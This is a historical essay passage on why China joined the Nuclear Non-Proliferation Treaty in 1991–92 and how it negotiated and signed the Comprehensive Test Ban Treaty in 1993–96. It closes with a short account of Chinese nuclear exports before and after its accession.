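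The superpowers had also begun to disarm. They had agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and on 31 July 1991 Gorbachev and President Bush signed START, the first treaty to cut their long-range nuclear forces. China had been making its conditions for joining such talks harder to meet. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* notes that in the early 1980s China asked the superpowers to halve their arsenals first, but by 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts, which left Beijing to judge how much was enough. START did not go that far. But the NPT did not require China to negotiate over its own warheads on any timetable, so China could join the treaty and keep this condition.

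### The Algerian reactor

In early 1991, American satellites detected a reactor that China had been building in the Algerian desert for about three years. It was far from any town and had no power lines, and its cooling towers looked too big for the 10 to 15 megawatts that China said it would produce. American officials feared that Algeria would use it to make plutonium for weapons. The IAEA had not known about the reactor, although China had promised to require IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear exports.

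China first denied the press reports. On 30 April its foreign ministry published a detailed defence, which was unusual at the time. It said the two governments had signed their agreement in February 1983, before China joined the IAEA, so China had no duty to ask for inspections. Algeria had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. Two days later the Algerian ambassador in Washington said inspectors could come once the reactor was finished.

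The Chinese had been less secretive than Washington believed. In late 1988 they had given a copy of the contract to Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador who had negotiated with them in 1985, but his office did not tell the rest of the government until 1991. By the time American newspapers reported this in November, the affair had already damaged China's standing in Congress. Senator Joseph Biden called China a "rogue elephant among the community of nations".

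Congress could do China serious harm because it voted every year on whether China should keep most-favoured-nation status, which let its goods enter the United States at ordinary tariff rates. In July 1991 both houses voted to attach conditions to that status, including some on weapons exports. Losing it would have cost China far more than it could earn from selling reactors.

European governments put much less pressure on China. The French foreign minister raised the Algerian reactor in Beijing in April 1991, but in May European officials and companies rejected the idea of tying nuclear trade with China to its export record because they wanted the business. China could probably still have bought European reactors if it had stayed outside the NPT.

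Iraq's nuclear program made governments more nervous about nuclear exports. After the Gulf War ended in February 1991, UN inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly working on several ways to enrich uranium, even though it was a party to the NPT and had accepted IAEA inspections of the sites it declared. Other governments concluded that they needed stricter rules, though a Chinese critic of the treaty could have used Iraq as proof that it did not work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1991), a group of exporting countries that did not include China, had already met in the Netherlands in March to discuss "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and nuclear weapons uses. In his annual report to Congress on proliferation, President Bush cited events "in Iraq and elsewhere" as proof of the subject's importance (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992).

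It is uncertain whether Iraq's nuclear programme affected China's decision. When Heilmann asked Sha Zukang if the programme had weakened his trust in the treaty, Sha said no, and added that he would have remembered it if it had been important. But he then talked about Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, so he may not have been thinking of the 1991 discoveries about the programme.

### France's decision to join

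On 3 June 1991 President François Mitterrand announced that France would join the NPT. Until then, China had stayed outside the treaty alongside a Western democracy that also had nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council. France had promised in 1968 to behave as if it were a party, so joining changed little for the French, but it would leave China as the only one of the five nuclear powers outside the treaty. The best-known of the other non-members would be India, Pakistan and Israel, all of which other governments suspected of building bombs.

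The developing countries for which China claimed to speak were also joining the treaty. Of the four states that had voted against it at the United Nations in 1968, only Cuba had still not joined. According to the US government's status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Albania joined in September 1990, Zambia in May 1991 and Tanzania in June. South Africa, which had secretly built several bombs and then dismantled them, joined on 10 July 1991. By that summer most of the countries that had once resented the treaty had accepted it, and China could no longer easily claim to be staying out on their behalf.

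Reginald Bartholomew, the American under secretary of state for international security affairs, visited Beijing in the same month as Mitterrand's announcement. He asked about Algeria and said that the United States "very much" wanted China to sign the NPT. China's decision followed within weeks, so the timing doesn't show whether French accession or American pressure had more effect. But American negotiators had been urging China to join since the early 1980s and had always settled for less than membership, while France's decision was new.

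### Li Peng's announcement

On 10 August 1991 Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided "in principle" to join the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reports that Li said the purpose was to promote the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. He did not explain how joining would achieve this or give a date. A foreign ministry spokesman later said that China would attach no conditions.

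Kaifu was the first head of government of a major industrial democracy to visit Beijing since the killings. Japan had already resumed its loans, and his visit completed the repair of relations between the two countries. Japan was also the only country that had suffered a nuclear attack, and Kaifu's spokesman said that for this reason its policy was to urge other states to join the treaty. By giving Kaifu the news, Li rewarded the government that had done most to end China's isolation, and gave Kaifu a success that Japanese voters would value. China also avoided appearing to give in to Washington. The White House welcomed the decision too, calling it "something that we have been seeking for a long time".

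China was making peace with several neighbours at once. On the day Li met Kaifu, China and Vietnam, enemies since the late 1970s, issued a joint communiqué on restoring normal relations. Li told Kaifu that his government was making a conscious effort with the countries around it.

John Major, the British prime minister, visited in September to sign an agreement on a new airport for Hong Kong. Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament, notes that he and Li discussed China's decision to join the NPT. That autumn China promised to report to the IAEA its larger sales of nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons and its larger purchases from them.

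### From the decision to the accession

China continued to sell nuclear technology while it prepared to join the treaty. In July 1991 a Chinese diplomat in Washington wrote to the *Washington Post* that China had "struck no nuclear deals with Iran". On 4 November the foreign ministry admitted that Chinese companies had signed contracts in 1989 and 1991 to supply Iran with a miniature reactor and an electromagnetic separator, a machine for sorting isotopes. Iraq had been using a related technology to enrich uranium for weapons. The ministry said the equipment was for medicine, research and training, and that China had asked the IAEA to apply safeguards before shipping it.

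The false denial did not help China's credibility, but the sales themselves were compatible with the NPT, which China was about to join. Iran was a party to the treaty, which promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States wanted all nuclear sales to Iran to stop, including those under inspection, but the treaty did not require this.

By late 1991 the United States had begun to meet some of the demands China had been making since the 1960s. In September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad. On 18 December the South Korean president declared that no nuclear weapons remained in his country. In 1959 Zhou Enlai had condemned the arrival of American nuclear weapons there.

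The Soviet Union dissolved on 26 December 1991. Three days later the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, approved accession to the NPT. The Soviet collapse gave China's leaders another reason to go through with a decision Li had already announced in August. They now governed the largest remaining communist state, and foreigners were asking whether it would collapse too.

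China deposited the formal document for joining the NPT in London on 9 March 1992. The foreign minister, Qian Qichen, spoke that day at the Royal Institute of International Affairs. His speech survives in a Spanish version from the Chinese embassy in Chile, *La reforma y apertura de China y las relaciones chino-británicas* (Qian, 1992). He assured his listeners that China would not go the way of the Soviet Union, that economic reform would continue, and that China expected to import at least 300 billion dollars' worth of goods over the next five years. He also said that Britain and China, as permanent members of the Security Council, shared a responsibility for world peace. Joining the NPT supported that claim, but Qian did not mention the treaty, evidently because he thought trade would interest his audience more.

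China deposited a second copy in Washington on 17 March, while Congress was trying to override Bush's veto of a bill that would have put conditions on China's tariffs. The House of Representatives had voted to override the veto on 11 March, but the Senate upheld it on 18 March. No known document shows that Beijing chose its dates with these votes in mind. Still, the accession gave Bush a recent example of what he could achieve without threatening China's trade.

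France took longer than China to join. The French Senate's foreign affairs committee was still reporting on the bill in April (Cabanel 1992, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*), and France acceded on 3 August. The treaty had more than 150 parties when the US Department of State welcomed the French in *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). China had therefore responded to France's promise to join, and its quicker procedure made France the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to do so.

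### What China said when it joined

China attached to its accession a five-point statement, which Britain printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *First Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc., for 1992* (1992). The Chinese government claimed to have stood "all along" for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, but did not mention that it had attacked the treaty for more than two decades. It said it was joining to advance this goal and preserve international peace, and that it had taken into account the "aspirations and demands" of the many countries without nuclear weapons.

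China had dropped the words "fraud" and "monopoly", as well as "discriminatory", which Premier Zhao had still used in 1984. It kept a milder version of its old objection. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, it said, was "not an end in itself" but a step towards abolishing them, and could not fully succeed unless the nuclear powers also disarmed.

China asked the countries with the largest arsenals to be the first to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and to make drastic cuts in those they had. Once they had made real progress, China proposed, all the nuclear powers could attend a broad disarmament conference. In 1963 China had wanted a world conference immediately, but by 1992 it had a sizeable arsenal of its own and wanted the Americans and Russians to disarm considerably before anyone asked it to negotiate.

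The statement also listed five measures that governments should take:

- every nuclear-weapon state should promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and they should conclude an agreement to that effect;
- they should promise in a legal instrument never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries or zones without them;
- they should support nuclear-weapon-free zones and respect their status;
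- every state with nuclear weapons abroad should bring them home;
- the major space powers should stop developing space weapons.

China had made the first promise in 1964, had no nuclear weapons abroad, and had signed protocols for the Latin American and South Pacific nuclear-weapon-free zones, so most of the list asked other governments to adopt Chinese policy. The demand about space was newer and came after the Reagan administration had begun work on space-based missile defences. China had dropped its 1963 demand that all countries give up their foreign military bases.

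None of this limited China's obligations. Sha later called the text a "statement of reservations", but a legal reservation changes how a treaty applies to the state making it, and China did not try to do that. The text said what others "should" do. China would remain bound by the NPT even if they did nothing, which is consistent with the foreign ministry's assurance in August that it would set no conditions.

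In 1992 China dealt with Taiwan's participation in one sentence, declaring that the Taiwan authorities' signature of 1968 and ratification of 1970 were "illegal and null and void". In the 1960s it had treated Taiwan's signature on a treaty as a trap. According to the American status list, the United States still regarded the authorities on Taiwan as bound by the treaty's obligations, and those authorities said that they would continue to observe them. This suited everyone reasonably well, since Beijing could say that only one Chinese government belonged to the treaty, while Taiwan remained under restrictions that Beijing had good reason to want.

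### What China gave up and what it gained

Joining the NPT did not require China to reduce its arsenal, stop testing or stop making material for bombs. On 21 May 1992, ten weeks after the accession, China carried out its largest underground test. Most estimates put the yield above half a megaton.

Nor did China have to admit inspectors anywhere new. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes its existing safeguards on civilian facilities as voluntary.

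The treaty mainly restricted China's dealings with states that had no nuclear weapons. China could no longer lawfully help them get such weapons or sell them nuclear material without safeguards. It had already promised in the 1980s to do neither, but a premier's promise could be vague, and Beijing could decide for itself what it meant. Joining made these commitments legally binding, and other parties could now accuse China of breaking the treaty.

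Joining the treaty would have required China to give up much more ten years earlier. American intelligence believed that China gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation* describes some of China's actions in that decade as ones that would clearly have violated the NPT had China been a party. China had a strategic reason to help, because a nuclear-armed Pakistan would keep India occupied. By 1992 Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb, so it had less need of the help that China gave up the right to provide.

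Joining the NPT also meant giving up less trade than it would have earlier. Between 1982 and 1987, Chinese companies had sold India at least 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium, without safeguards. India was China's rival, so the motive was presumably money. China had since promised to end such sales, and the NPT mostly confirmed that promise. The treaty also left China considerable room for interpretation. It has no detailed list of forbidden exports and no procedure for punishing violators, and it barely covers the dual-use goods that supplier countries had begun to discuss in 1991.

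Compliance with the general duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith was harder to measure, but the duty gave other countries a legal basis for asking what China was doing about its own weapons. China answered in advance in its accession statement, saying that the United States and Russia had to act first.

In return China gained a say in the treaty's future. As a nuclear-weapon state it could veto amendments, and as a party it could vote at the 1995 conference on how long the treaty should last. If it had stayed out, the other four nuclear powers would have settled that question without it, much as the treaty had been written without it in the 1960s. Membership also gave China a better legal defence for its exports. When Washington objected to a safeguarded nuclear sale to Iran, Beijing could reply that both buyer and seller were obeying the NPT.

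Joining the treaty did not bring China some of the benefits it might have hoped for. The American law of 1990 still blocked nuclear cooperation, so China got no American reactors. Later in 1992, members of Congress kept trying to attach conditions to the tariff rates on Chinese goods. They could no longer complain that China refused to join the treaty, but they could still complain about what it sold.

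Staying out of the treaty had meanwhile become riskier for China. Before 1991, its refusal to join looked like a principled objection that France and many developing countries shared. After that, every dispute over a Chinese reactor would have raised the question of why China was the only one of the five nuclear powers that would not accept the common rules. That could have mattered most in the US Congress, where China's critics had a yearly vote on its trade.

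### The reasons Chinese officials gave

Sha gave Heilmann a partly historical explanation for China's long refusal to join the NPT. He said China had lived under American sanctions for decades, with almost no diplomatic or commercial contact with the developed countries. The governments that wrote the treaty were the same ones that had tried to isolate China, and he said China did "not have any responsibilities" for their agreements.

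Sha gave two reasons for the change. First, China opened up under Deng and established relations with almost all the major powers, which changed how its officials saw the treaties those powers had made. Second, the superpowers reached agreements with each other, as did their military alliances. "The trend was very clear," Sha said, and a big country like China "should at least show our willingness" while keeping its own views on the treaty.

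The opening under Deng cannot explain why China decided to join in 1991 and not, say, in 1985, when it already had embassies in all the important capitals. The arms agreements of 1987 to 1991 fit the date better. Sha did not cite the Tiananmen sanctions, the Algerian reactor or the French decision as reasons for joining. His silence is weak evidence that they did not matter, because he was speaking 24 years later and, as a retired Chinese ambassador on the record, was unlikely to volunteer that his government had acted under pressure.

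Scholars have put more weight on China's reputation. Gill and Medeiros write that it was "no coincidence" that China joined while it was trying to remake its image through the diplomatic offensive it began after Tiananmen and the Cold War. Nanthasakunkan's 2010 thesis at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, *China and Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty*, also concludes that China wanted to restore its image as a responsible major power. It lists China's dealings with Iran, Pakistan and Algeria, and France's accession to the treaty, among the things that had damaged that image. In Zhan's more flattering account, China's international standing was rising after the Cold War, and arms control became an important way for it to deal with the other powers.

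There is very little evidence of what China's leaders said to one another about joining. The foreign ministry opened some of its files from 1949 to 1965 to researchers in the 2000s and later withdrew most of them. It has never released those for 1989 to 1992, and the records of the party leadership and the armed forces are also closed. Sha described a heated internal argument over China's position at the 1995 NPT conference, but nobody has published a comparable account of the decision to join. It is not known who proposed joining, whether the nuclear industry or the army objected, or how settled the decision was before Mitterrand's announcement.

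By the early 1990s, internal rules gave the foreign ministry a part in reviewing major nuclear contracts, which the nuclear ministry had previously approved alone. Embarrassment over Algeria may have hastened the change. By about the time China joined the treaty, the diplomats had gained some influence over the foreign sales they had to answer for.

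## 1993 to 1996: negotiating and signing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The CTBT would restrict China's own weapons programme, which its earlier commitments had barely constrained. The NPT, for example, restricted what China could do for other countries' weapons programmes. A country that stops testing can keep its existing warheads and build more of them, but it cannot be confident that a substantially new design will work. Gill and Medeiros describe the CTBT as the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons capabilities.

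A ban would also stop the five nuclear powers at very different points. Poole (1996), in *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*, gives the final totals as counted by Greenpeace, the environmental group:

| State | Nuclear tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
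| China | 45 | July 1996 |

The United States had tested about 23 times as often as China. Britain had conducted 45 tests, the same number as China, but unlike China it had a partner in the United States. It used the American test site in Nevada and exchanged weapon designs with the Americans, so its scientists could draw on far more than 45 explosions.

Data from past tests would matter even more once testing stopped, because weapons laboratories would have to rely on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and on computer simulations, which they check against that data. The United States had the most data and was spending heavily on a programme to maintain its warheads without testing. Chinese strategists also feared that the United States would build effective missile defences. China's small force existed to strike back after an attack, and it might need better warheads to get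 enough of them through those defences.

### A test and a promise on the same day

On 5 October 1993 China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur, although the other four nuclear powers had paused their testing. The same day it promised to help conclude a test ban "no later than 1996", according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. For the next three years China negotiated a ban while continuing to test.

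The talks began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The five nuclear powers also met privately, so China now belonged to the kind of small group whose private deals it had resented in 1963. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, told Heilmann that the five took turns chairing these meetings, a week at a time.

China was in no hurry to finish the test ban treaty. The non-aligned countries wanted it completed before April 1995, when the parties to the NPT would meet to decide the NPT's future. China and France prevented this, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report from Geneva by a British disarmament group. China wanted to continue testing, and France wanted to keep the option open until it had elected a new president.

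China tested six times between June 1994 and July 1996, more than twice its average rate. Gill and Medeiros take this as a sign of urgency among the weapons scientists, particularly because some of the tests took place in July and August, months in which China had never tested before. China had tested about as quickly once before, in the late 1970s, when it had no deadline to meet.

### The weapons scientists and the diplomats

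The armed forces and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign a test ban and needed more tests first, though they did not oppose a ban in principle. The foreign ministry replied that China's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake. It also said that a ban would discourage other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further, and help create the peaceful conditions that China's economy needed. Sha himself put much of this case to the military leadership.

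Chinese views on the test ban did not divide neatly between the military and the diplomats. Zou Yunhua, a serving officer who joined the delegation in Geneva, wrote as early as January 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development". Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that China would not sign unconditionally and called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable".

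The leadership eventually sided with the foreign ministry. Gill and Medeiros, who drew partly on interviews in Beijing, think the leadership had probably decided in principle by 1993 to sign the treaty. It may have expected at that point that China could keep testing until the treaty took effect, or under an exemption for peaceful explosions. If so, the later argument was mainly about how much work the laboratories could finish before testing had to stop, and the leadership gave them almost three years.

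China's weapons designers may also have needed further tests less than they said. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress alleged that China had stolen information about several American warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced. The Chinese government answered that its own scientists had already learned in the 1970s and 1980s how to make nuclear weapons smaller and how to design a neutron bomb. The government had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and how much information China stole, if any, is still disputed. But if either account is even partly true, China's designers were further ahead in 1996 than most foreigners assumed, and had less to lose by ending tests.

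### Sha Zukang and the extension of the NPT

The NPT came up for renewal during the test-ban talks. Its initial term was 25 years, and in April 1995 the parties met in New York to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted an indefinite extension. Many non-aligned countries were disappointed with how little the nuclear powers had disarmed and did not want to give up the chance to reconsider the treaty.

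The result seemed uncertain at the time, though it now looks inevitable. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti 2020) brought together many of the diplomats who had been there. Barely half the parties had attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994, and Western governments feared they did not have the votes.

Sha told Heilmann he had worked with American officials for almost three years towards an indefinite extension and had assumed his government agreed. When he reached New York, he discovered that the other side had won the argument in Beijing and that he was instructed to support a 25-year extension. "That shocked me," he said. Qian Qichen, the foreign minister, formally led the delegation but stayed for only one day of the debate, which left Sha in charge.

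The argument for a 25-year extension resembled China's old argument against the treaty. The argument was that an indefinite extension would justify the five nuclear powers in keeping their weapons for ever, and that the developed countries had not given others the promised help with peaceful nuclear energy.

Sha tried to change his instructions. He pointed out to his colleagues and superiors that many of the countries sponsoring an indefinite extension were small, poor states with excellent relations with China. Beijing had a longstanding rule against working against the wishes of developing countries, so it would be "politically wrong" to oppose them now. He also argued that a fixed term would encourage proliferation, because a government that wanted the bomb could spend 25 years preparing and then acquire it legally when the treaty ran out. Finally, he noted that extension required only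 a majority of the treaty's 178 parties, and more than 90 had already signed the proposal. In his view, the NPT had in effect been extended already, and China would gain nothing by opposing it.

By his account, Beijing gave way. Sha then went to persuade the non-aligned countries. He told Ali Alatas, the Indonesian foreign minister, that the outcome was settled and that those countries should ask for something in return.

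If a majority had already formed, as Sha's last argument assumed, China's vote could not have changed the result, and his success mattered less. He thought that some sponsors might have withdrawn had China led a group against them, which is possible but cannot be tested. He was also recalling these events 21 years later, and said he had never told the story before. In the same interview he misdated China's accession to the NPT, and he said a non-aligned meeting took place in Jakarta, while Onderco and Nuti place it in Bandung. However, their figure of 104 signatures for indefinite extension is fairly close to his recollection of "almost 100". If his account is right, China came close to breaking with the other four nuclear powers only three years after joining the treaty.

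The conference extended the NPT indefinitely on 11 May 1995, without a vote. The parties also adopted principles that called for a test ban by 1996 and for "utmost restraint" in testing until it took effect. China tested again on 15 May.

### The last country still testing

Japan suspended its grants to China in response to the May test. After another Chinese test in August, it froze them for the rest of the year, and its parliament passed a resolution of protest. Some analysts believed that China then called off a test planned for the autumn to avoid losing more aid.

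Japan was careful to limit its response, and kept in place the low-interest loans that made up most of its official funding for China. It considered suspending them after China's test of July 1996 but again did not, and late that year it began negotiating a new package worth about $5.3 billion. It restored the grants in March 1997. Beijing lost a modest amount of money, although continued testing would have put much more at risk.

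Officials in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, the republics near Lop Nur, lodged formal protests between 1994 and 1996 over fallout and other damage from the tests, and demonstrators gathered outside Chinese embassies there. In July 1996 President Jiang Zemin said that China "fully understands" the concerns of the Central Asian states, but that there was no evidence of harm.

In June 1995 France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced that it would resume testing in the South Pacific. Public anger turned mainly on France, which drew some attention away from China. France carried out the sixth and last test of the series in January 1996. After that, China was the only country still testing, while it took part in negotiations to ban all tests.

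This was especially awkward because China claimed to speak for the developing world, which almost universally supported a test ban. In December 1995 China felt obliged to oppose a UN General Assembly resolution urging an end to testing. Gill and Medeiros conclude that international pressure strongly influenced China's decision to sign, a view close to Alastair Iain Johnston's theory of social influence.

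The pressure explains why China signed the treaty better than it explains when China stopped testing. Apart from the test it may have cancelled in 1995, China seems to have carried out the tests it wanted before the deadline it set in 1993. But if it had refused to sign, it would have faced the same criticism every year, and France would no longer have shared it.

### Peaceful explosions

After deciding to sign, China still had much to negotiate. The nuclear powers first disagreed about how small an explosion had to be for the treaty to allow it. The United States wanted to allow tests with a yield of up to four pounds of TNT, while France reportedly wanted a limit of at least 100 tons. China officially opposed any allowance and proposed banning every weapon test "which releases nuclear energy". According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), China feared that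 only the United States had the technology to learn much from very small explosions, and privately it would have liked a limit of several hundred tons. In August 1995 France and the United States decided to support a ban with no exceptions for small tests, and Britain followed in September. China accepted the common wording for weapon tests on 28 March 1996.

China still would not accept a ban on "any other nuclear explosion". It wanted to exempt explosions for peaceful purposes, such as mining and large construction projects. The United States had abandoned its programme of peaceful explosions in 1977. The Soviet Union had carried out more than a hundred, amid growing doubts about their safety and cost. China had never tried one. Sha argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology for ever.

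A nuclear device for digging a canal is essentially a bomb, and almost every other delegation doubted that inspectors could stop its designers from learning anything of military use. China offered strict international monitoring and proposed to reserve the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions to the recognised nuclear powers. India, which called its 1974 explosion peaceful, then suggested adding any country that had already conducted one, but China did not want to share the right with India. Pakistan, usually China's friend, opposed allowing such explosions at all.

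At first, many negotiators thought the exemption was a bargaining chip. By late 1995 some suspected that China was using it to delay the treaty until the American elections of November 1996, hoping that a Republican president would reject the ban and take the blame. Gill and Medeiros also think that China's early positions were partly meant to gain time for its testing programme.

In February 1996 Iran proposed a compromise under which the treaty would ban peaceful nuclear explosions but allow exceptions if four-fifths of the parties agreed. Several countries were interested because they expected no request would ever get that many votes. Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) describes how campaigners persuaded them that the clause would give weapons laboratories an excuse to keep designing nuclear devices. Johnson was reporting from Geneva for disarmament groups at the time and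 shared the campaigners' view, but delegations did turn against the Iranian text that spring.

China gave way on 6 June, when Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Around the same time, China announced that it would stop testing after one more explosion. The timing fits the suspicion that it had been stalling, though Johnson thinks that it had also staked too much prestige on the exemption to simply drop it.

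Canada helped draft a compromise that let China say it had kept open the possibility of peaceful nuclear explosions, while other states could be confident that none would be allowed. Under the final treaty, any party may ask a review conference to consider such explosions. The conference must agree by consensus, and a separate conference must then amend the treaty with no party objecting. The first review is due ten years after the treaty takes effect, and the treaty has not yet taken effect.

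### Intelligence and inspections

Disagreement over verification had kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, and verification was still contentious. The negotiators agreed fairly easily on an international network of monitoring stations, but found it much harder to agree on what other evidence a government could use to request an inspection on another country's territory.

The United States wanted to allow any kind of information, including its own satellite and other intelligence. It pointed out that inspectors had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude all national intelligence, and both said the United States had made false claims about them. In China's case, the United States had claimed in 1993 that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search found none.

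China's broader objection was that American satellites and sensors were far better than anyone else's, so a rule that admitted national intelligence would give Washington the most influence over who came under suspicion. China proposed that the treaty organisation have its own satellites and sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion. Other delegations thought these unnecessary, and in March 1996 Sha said China would review its position.

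China mostly lost this argument. The final treaty allows a government to base its request on data from the international stations, its own technical intelligence, or both. The government must have obtained the intelligence by means consistent with international law, a condition intended to exclude ordinary spying.

China did better on the vote needed to approve an inspection. Some delegations favoured a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop it. China insisted on a "green light" system, which required the council's approval, and wanted that approval to take a two-thirds majority. It also proposed compulsory consultation first. India, Pakistan and Israel also worried that foreigners would use inspections to look at sensitive sites.

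China and the United States each treated inspections as a possible reason to reject the treaty. On 28 June, Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat chairing the talks, presented what he hoped was a final text. The United States publicly opposed reopening it, but then agreed to reopen it for China. The two governments settled on requiring at least 30 votes on the 51-member council to approve an inspection, more than a simple majority (26) but less than two-thirds (34). Ramaker included the change in the text he issued on 14 August.

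The Indians were furious that the treaty text could be amended for China but not for them. Indian newspapers concluded that a country needed to be a recognised nuclear power to get its way. China had made much the same complaint about the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

### No first use

China also wanted the treaty to cover more than testing. It proposed a paragraph in the preamble urging the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use or threaten to use them against states that had none. It also wanted a separate article on guarantees for those states.

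The other four nuclear powers refused. Many non-aligned countries liked the idea of guarantees but did not think they belonged in a test ban, and would not risk the treaty over them. China could see how little support it had when Ramaker circulated an outline in March 1996 that put China's article on guarantees at the end, in brackets, along with its proposals on peaceful explosions and nuclear energy.

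The treaty included none of China's language on no first use. China had already agreed, in September 1995, to drop its demand that the preamble call for the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons, a phrase it had used since 1963, and settled for the milder wording on disarmament that the NPT parties had adopted that May. These concessions did not weaken China militarily, because its own promise of no first use still stood. But China had accepted a test ban without a mutual no-first-use pledge, thirty years after refusing even to discuss a ban linked to one.

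### The 44 states that must ratify

China's remaining demand did the most lasting damage to the treaty. It concerned which countries would have to ratify before the ban took effect.

Most treaties of this kind need a certain number of ratifications to take effect, and Japan and Australia suggested between 30 and 60. China, Russia and Britain insisted that the treaty require ratification by every country able to test, meaning the five nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Johnson attributes China's position to its rivalry with India. Beijing wanted to be an equal among the five but did not want India to gain the same status or become a serious nuclear competitor. It would have been hard to persuade the Chinese armed forces to accept a ban that bound China and left India free to test.

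India had said it would not sign unless the nuclear powers agreed to a timetable for giving up their weapons. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India could not accept the treaty in its existing form or any wording that interfered with its right to stay out. Six days later India withdrew its stations from the planned monitoring network. Several governments sought a clause that would let the treaty take effect without every listed state, but China, Russia and Britain rejected all such proposals.

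Ramaker finally listed 44 states, all members of the Geneva conference that, according to the IAEA, had nuclear power or research reactors. Twenty years later, Sha still defended the list as "based on science and technical data". It was also a tactful way to include India, Israel and Pakistan without naming them as a special group, since naming them might have looked like recognition of their nuclear status.

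India used the conference's consensus rule to veto the treaty in Geneva. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly instead, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. China had won its point about which states must ratify before the treaty can take effect, but this requirement could not force India to sign, as China had wanted it to. China is also one of the required states and still has not ratified, so it too can keep the treaty from taking effect.

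The list also raised doubts about when China would stop testing. Sha had said earlier that China would stop "once a CTBT has entered into force", and some negotiators suspected that China meant to continue testing until then. With India on the list, China could have continued indefinitely.

### The last test and the signature

On 29 July 1996, the day the conference resumed in Geneva after a month's break, China carried out its 45th test at Lop Nur and announced that it would begin a moratorium the next day. Poole reports an estimated yield of about 5,000 tons of TNT, a quarter to a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Such a small explosion may have been intended to calibrate instruments for later computer simulations or to check a single weapon component.

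*Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Qin 1996) contains the text of the moratorium announcement. The government called the moratorium a response to "the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon States" and a step towards disarmament. It then devoted a long passage to the workers, scientists and soldiers who had built the bomb under "extremely difficult conditions", and sent them its greetings and respect. Gill and Medeiros reasonably read this as an effort to console the people who had lost the argument.

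The government also made five appeals to other countries, most of them repeated from its 1992 NPT statement. It now asked the major nuclear powers to abandon nuclear deterrence. It also objected to missile defences that would upset the strategic balance and to weapons in space. China's own weapons scientists worried about this danger, which the test ban did nothing to prevent.

China set no end date for the moratorium and did not make it depend on what other countries did. It also stopped testing more than two weeks before it got its compromise on inspections, while India was still threatening to block the treaty. If China had only wanted to sign and go on testing, it could have kept testing until the treaty took effect, as Sha had once said it would.

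The CTBT opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996, and all five nuclear powers signed that day. In a declaration accompanying its signature, China opposed any spying under the cover of verification. It also said that it would keep its nuclear weapons safe, reliable and effective until every country had given them up.

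## 1996 to 2026: what the commitments did and did not restrain

China has joined no major nuclear treaty since it signed the CTBT in September 1996. It has mostly stopped the kind of nuclear exports that alarmed other governments in the 1980s, more because of American pressure than because of the NPT. It has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, though the United States accuses it of conducting one in secret. Its arsenal, which no treaty limits, is growing faster than any other country's.

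### Nuclear exports before and after 1992

As far as outsiders know, China gave its most dangerous help to other countries' nuclear programmes before it joined the NPT in March 1992:

| Country | Before March 1992 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | A bomb design and highly enriched uranium, according to American intelligence | Magnets for enriching uranium, without safeguards; power reactors, with safeguards |
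| Algeria | A reactor, at first without safeguards | Completion of the same reactor, with safeguards |
| Iran | A miniature reactor and an isotope separator; about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium, which Iran hid from inspectors | Plans for larger reactors and a uranium conversion plant, which China dropped by 1997 |

China's early help to Pakistan had effects long after China joined the treaty. In 2004 inspectors dismantling Libya's nuclear programme found bomb drawings with Chinese text, which had evidently come through Pakistan. Zhou Enlai had reportedly refused in 1970 to sell Libya a bomb, but China could not control what Pakistanis did with a design they already had.

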